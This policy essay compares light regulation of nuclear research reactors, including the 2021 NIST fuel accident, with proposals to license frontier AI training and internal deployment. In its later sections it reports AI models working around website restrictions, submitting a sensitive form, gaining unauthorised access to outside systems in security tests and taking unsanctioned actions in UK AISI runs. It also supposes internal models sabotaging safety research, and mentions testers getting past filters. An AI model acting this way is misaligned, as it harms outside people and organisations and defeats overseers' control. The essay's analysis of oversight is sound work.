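For AI, the difference between the two legal tests matters because research produces both papers and models. The constitutional argument against restricting researchers is strong when the government wants to suppress a paper, but much weaker when a laboratory wants to train a very powerful model, even if it never means to sell the model. A law could require a licence for the training run and still let the researchers publish their methods, although someone else might then use those methods to train a similar model without a licence.

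### The bills before Congress

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The third bill in the table is a revised version of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026).

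| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Sen. Schiff | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Rep. Trahan |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations |
| Main control | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or external deployment | No binding federal safety standards |

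The MONITOR Act has the clearest licence. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. It would require approval before release, so it would not by itself cover a model that a developer trained and kept for its own use. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, its sponsor, Schiff (2026), had in September praised the idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies and said that the law should require it.

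The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, addresses the gap directly by having government evaluators test a model before its developer uses it internally. It would also let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and how much goes into developing them. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" of the work, and Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Most of these powers would start after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

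The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act also took account of danger before a model's release. It defined a catastrophic risk as one that could arise from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment" and contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about that version, says its duties increased with the developer's size. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have had to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A "large" developer, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months, would also have needed a public safety framework and an annual independent audit.

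The revenue condition is the part of these bills most like the line between research and commercial reactors. A laboratory that spent billions on a powerful model but sold almost nothing would not have counted as a large developer, and so would have avoided the audit. Like the 2019 sales limits for reactors, the condition does not measure danger, so an AI law that used it would need a separate test of how dangerous a model is.

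A fourth bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Rep. Whitesides's office announced, would only gather information. It would have CAISI track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors, without requiring a licence. That might suit a legislature that worries about automated research but does not yet know where to set a limit.

### Whether licences would protect large companies

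A common objection to AI licensing is that it would help the companies that already dominate the field. A large developer can afford lawyers, auditors and secure data centres, while a new competitor may run out of money before it gets permission to start. Smith, who favours licensing, warns that overly complex rules could lock in "a handful of powerful companies". A development licence is the greater threat to competition, because a newcomer would have to pay for it before having anything to sell.

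The usual reply is to set the threshold high. In the press release from Rep. Obernolte's office on the July FRONTIER Act, Rep. Franklin argued that tying the rules to large research budgets would let smaller innovators get on with building technology. Ball and Ramakrishnan say the same of their $1 billion threshold. That threshold should also last longer than a limit on training compute, which covers more developers as computing gets cheaper. The sponsors of the California bill ran into this problem and added a second condition, that training must have cost at least $100 million.

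This answers the objection for start-ups and university laboratories, but only partly for a company trying to catch up with the leaders. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. That is 2 percent of the budget of a company that has just crossed a $1 billion threshold, but 0.1 percent for a rival that spends $20 billion. Phasing in the duties or providing public subsidies for smaller applicants would narrow the difference.

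Large companies can also try to shape the rules, and high thresholds do nothing to prevent this. These companies do not always push for strict rules. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and seemed to put the company's business interests ahead of its safety concerns.

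Another answer is antitrust review, which Congress strengthened for commercial reactors in 1970 and which Smith, ControlAI, and Ball and Ramakrishnan do not discuss. An AI regulator with a similar power could, for example, require a dominant developer to share access to its computing power as a condition of a licence, but the review could add months to an application.

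## Checking whether AI research is less dangerous than AI deployment

The argument for regulating research more lightly than commercial use rests on three premises. Research units are small, so an accident at one does little damage. Few people are near enough to be harmed. And society gains when many people can try many kinds of experiment, which heavy regulation would discourage. Section 104(c) mentions only the third premise, as "widespread and diverse research". But dangerous research can be valuable too, so the value of research justifies light rules only if the research is also fairly safe.

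### Small reactors and short distances

For reactors, the first premise is true by a wide margin. American research reactors range from 0.1 watts to 20 megawatts of thermal power, while a typical commercial reactor produces 3,000 megawatts, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Research and Test Reactors*. Even the largest research reactor, NIST's, has less than 1 percent of the power of a typical commercial reactor. Many research reactors also have little radioactive material on site.

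A reactor's purpose and size go together for a physical reason. Researchers use a reactor for its radiation, and the heat is a by-product. A power company wants the heat, so it builds a much bigger reactor.

The second premise holds only because the first does. Many research reactors are on university campuses, and NIST's is in a suburb of Washington, so plenty of people live and work nearby. Those people are safe because the effects of an accident would not travel far. The emergency planning zone is often just the room that contains the reactor.

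About 3,000 researchers from more than 260 organisations use NIST's reactor each year. Their experiments with its neutrons can lead to better medicines, fuel cells and data storage.

### The fuel damage at NIST in 2021

NIST's reactor holds 30 fuel elements, and its operators replace or rearrange them about eight times a year. They must then check that each element has latched into place. In January 2021 they could not see the latches directly, so they relied on long tools and written procedures.

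One element came loose on 4 January, probably during a check of its height, according to the NRC's *Special Inspection Report No. 05000184/2022201* (2022). The evening shift then did the final latch check incorrectly. NIST had also introduced new refuelling tools with different dimensions, so operators could no longer confirm that an element had latched. Over the next month they started and stopped the coolant pumps many times, and the loose element shifted out of position.

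On 3 February the operators were raising the reactor towards full power when its output suddenly dropped. Too little coolant was reaching the displaced element, and part of it melted. Ninety seconds after the drop, a radiation alarm in the exhaust stack shut the reactor down, closed the building's doors and switched the ventilation to emergency mode. Six workers had radioactive contamination on their skin or clothes.

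The table gives the doses in millirem (thousandths of a rem) and compares them with those from the worst accident the NRC considered when it renewed the reactor's licence in 2009.

| | 2021 accident | Worst accident analysed in 2009 | Annual legal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the public, 400 metres away | Under 0.5 | 7 | 100 |
| Most exposed worker | Under 1,200 | 4,000 | 5,000 |

The worker figure may be too high because the badges that measured it were contaminated. The 2009 figure for the public is far below 1,000 millirem, the threshold that now separates testing facilities from ordinary research reactors. On that figure alone, NIST's reactor would not be a testing facility, although the Commission can classify a reactor as one for other reasons.

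The accident therefore supports the claim that research reactors pose little danger to the public. Although operators made a serious mistake and fuel melted, a neighbour would have received at most one two-hundredth of the yearly radiation limit.

The NRC identified seven apparent violations. Its inspectors also judged NIST's account of the causes incomplete, because it left out weaknesses in the organisation's attitude to safety. In August 2022, with NIST's agreement, the NRC issued a binding order that required outside scrutiny of management as well as changes to procedure, but it imposed no fine. NIST could not restart the reactor until March 2023, more than two years after the accident.

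### What inspectors missed

The accident reflects much less well on the NRC's oversight. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Special Inquiry into the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Oversight* (2023) found that NRC inspectors had several chances to notice the problem. They reviewed NIST refuelling logs that recorded four partly latched elements between 2016 and 2020, and reported nothing wrong. In 2019 NIST's safety committee warned of complacency among the staff, but the inspectors left this out of that year's inspection report.

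The refuelling procedure required operators to line up a tool with a mark that did not exist. One NRC official said an inspector could discover this only by watching the work or talking to the people who did it. Nobody from the NRC had watched the latch checks in the five years before the accident. The agency's guidance recommended about 37 direct observations a year at a reactor like NIST's, but inspectors averaged 14.

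The NRC had about four qualified inspectors for 30 research and test reactors, and it allowed only four hours for the whole inspection of fuel movements. It had last thoroughly revised the inspection programme in 2004. Other reactors had problems too. The University of Texas ran its reactor for nine months with two fuel elements of a type its licence did not permit, though this did not damage any fuel.

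Inspectors could have done much better under Section 104(c), because the NRC's guidance called for more observation than its staff carried out. But light regulation had turned into inattention. Low hazard gives an agency a reason to assign its people elsewhere, and a senior NRC executive suggested that research reactors may not have had the same priority as other work.

This was bad for research as well as for safety, because the reactor's users probably lost far more time in the two years without it than a few extra inspections would have taken. The public escaped harm because the reactor could not release much radioactive material. A regulator that gave equally little attention to a more dangerous technology could not count on the same outcome.

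### Why an unreleased model can be dangerous

The first premise is false at the frontier, where a training run is itself a research project. The developer studies the resulting model and then sells access to the same weights, rather than building a bigger model for commercial use. AI researchers also have a strong reason to build the largest models they can, because larger training runs generally produce more capable models.

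The version used inside the laboratory may even be more dangerous than the one customers use. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that developers often do research with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. An internal model may also be allowed to read private code, run programs on company servers or start new training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can normally do.

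Distance also gives little protection, because someone who steals a model's weights can run the model anywhere, without its safeguards. The developer still has the original, so it may not notice the theft. Nuclear material is much harder to steal from a research reactor, because there is little of it and the reactor's designers make it difficult to handle or disperse.

Internal deployment can do harm even if nobody steals the model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes what might happen if a model had goals that its developer did not intend, or if an attacker had tampered with it. The model could distort safety research, put weaknesses into software or corrupt the training data for later models. Customers might then receive a product that was damaged in this way even though it had passed its own tests.

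Nobody has shown that a model has done all this, but there is evidence that AI research can affect outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models acting in unintended ways on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. The models worked around restrictions and, in one kind of case, submitted a sensitive form. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

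The company had already disclosed four more serious incidents, in which models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces all four to a configuration mistake. The instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but the models had access to the real internet. Their usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, as is standard in such tests.

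One of the four cases happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until about seven months later, while NIST's alarm sounded after ninety seconds. A reactor's operators know what a leak looks like and can put a detector in its path, but Anthropic had to search millions of records for behaviour it had not expected. The cases show that a developer can lose control of an experiment without knowing it, so it is risky to write a law that assumes research exposes few people. They don't prove that research is as harmful as release.

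### Rules for internal use

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, an April 2025 primer on internal deployment, concluded that governance of the most advanced systems inside companies appeared absent. Later that year California passed SB 53 and New York passed the RAISE Act. Both laws require large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send regulators confidential summaries every quarter.

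Kwon and Casper find two weaknesses in these laws. Developers must review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. A model can move gradually from an experiment to everyday work, with no launch date to alert a regulator. Regulators also receive summaries instead of the underlying test data, and have no independent way to check those summaries.

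The European Union's AI Act has an exemption closer to Section 104(c), for AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think that using AI to speed up work on a commercial model should not qualify, since that research leads to a product. This is a sensible reading, but a laboratory may use the same model for scientific research and commercial development on the same day.

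Kwon and Casper contrast secrecy about internal AI with nuclear regulation, where NRC inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time. That comparison suits power plants better than research reactors. NIST's research reactor got two week-long inspections a year, and the inspectors spent much of them reading records. A regulator that relied on quarterly summaries from an AI company would repeat the weakest part of the NRC's practice, and the possible harm from an AI laboratory has no known upper limit.

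Outsiders can check more effectively if they test the safeguards themselves. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and found several new vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues also want developers to report how long their models work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The public would see only broad summaries, while regulators or trusted outside experts would receive the sensitive details, to keep competitors and attackers from using them.

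### What remains of the case for lighter rules

Releasing a model gives far more people the chance to misuse it. A company knows its employees and can withdraw their access, but a public product has anonymous users. Suppose that one person in a million would use a model for a serious crime. A company with 5,000 employees would probably have no such person, while a product with 100 million users would have about a hundred. An insider might do more damage with a helpful-only model than a customer could with the public version, but there would still be far fewer potential criminals among insiders than among customers.

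The calculation works only for deliberate misuse by people with ordinary access. It is little help to a regulator in assessing the risk of theft, which has to succeed only once, or of a model causing harm on its own. Much of the disagreement over research rules therefore depends on which harm people fear most. A legislator who worries mainly about fraud by customers has good reason to concentrate on release, while one who worries about stolen weights or automated AI research has to consider the stages before it.

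Most academic work is also far below the frontier. A model trained with 10^23 operations is a factor of 1,000 below the 10^26 threshold that several legislators have chosen. Full licensing could stop such work, because universities seldom have compliance departments. Small reactor owners had similar trouble with licence renewal.

Safety researchers often need access to the dangerous models themselves. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of the filters that block harmful requests. The testers found ways round the filters, and the companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards. A slow or expensive licence could have prevented this testing. That is a reason to give testers quick access, but not to exempt the developer that trained the model from licensing.

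A hazard threshold could protect small-scale research without exempting frontier laboratories. The NRC similarly gives testing facilities more review than ordinary research reactors.

A good measure is hard to find. A threshold based on training compute would probably have missed o1-mini. Charnock and colleagues note that a model can also become more dangerous after training, because extra computing power when it is used can raise its effective capabilities.

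Even the accident dose, which replaced thermal power as the measure for reactors, can only be estimated roughly. After the NIST accident, four computer models produced estimates of the public dose ranging from 0.00035 to 0.45 millirem, a more than thousandfold difference. The difference hardly mattered because every estimate was far below the limit of 100 millirem. AI has no agreed unit of harm and no comparable safety margin, so a measurement error could place a dangerous AI model below the limit.

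Compute may still be useful as a first filter, because a developer can estimate it before training begins. A regulator could then test the capabilities of models above a compute threshold, and keep the power to regulate a smaller model that turned out to be dangerous.

### An illustration with four activities

The following illustration uses two simplified rules. The purpose rule gives lighter treatment to anything done for research. The hazard rule gives lighter treatment to work with any model that used fewer than 10^26 operations in training and has no known dangerous capabilities.

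| Activity | Purpose rule | Hazard rule |
|---|---|---|
| A university trains a model with 10^23 FLOP | Light | Light |
| A company trains a model with 10^27 FLOP and does not release it | Light, if it counts as research | Strict |
| A company sells a small specialised model | Strict | Light |
| An outside institute tests a dangerous model | Light | Strict |

The rules give the same result only for the university. They differ most seriously on the company's unreleased model, which used 10,000 times as much computing as the university's. Under the purpose rule, the company could call the project research until it launched a product, and could use the model internally in the meantime. The hazard rule would apply from the start of training.

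The opposite mistake is to require a full licence for the small commercial model. If the model only sorts invoices, the licence would add cost and do almost nothing for safety. But a small model could be dangerous if, for example, its developer trained it on specialised biological data. A hazard rule based only on compute would miss such a model, so the rule also needs a test of capabilities.

The institute is the hardest case. It trains nothing, so a law that covered only training runs would not reach it. Strict treatment could delay work that makes models safer, but light treatment could let an experiment harm outsiders, as happened when the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that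 affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

A law could give a qualified institute access to a model within days and still require it to protect the weights, isolate the test from outside networks and report anything that escaped. The British institute has since stopped allowing internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.
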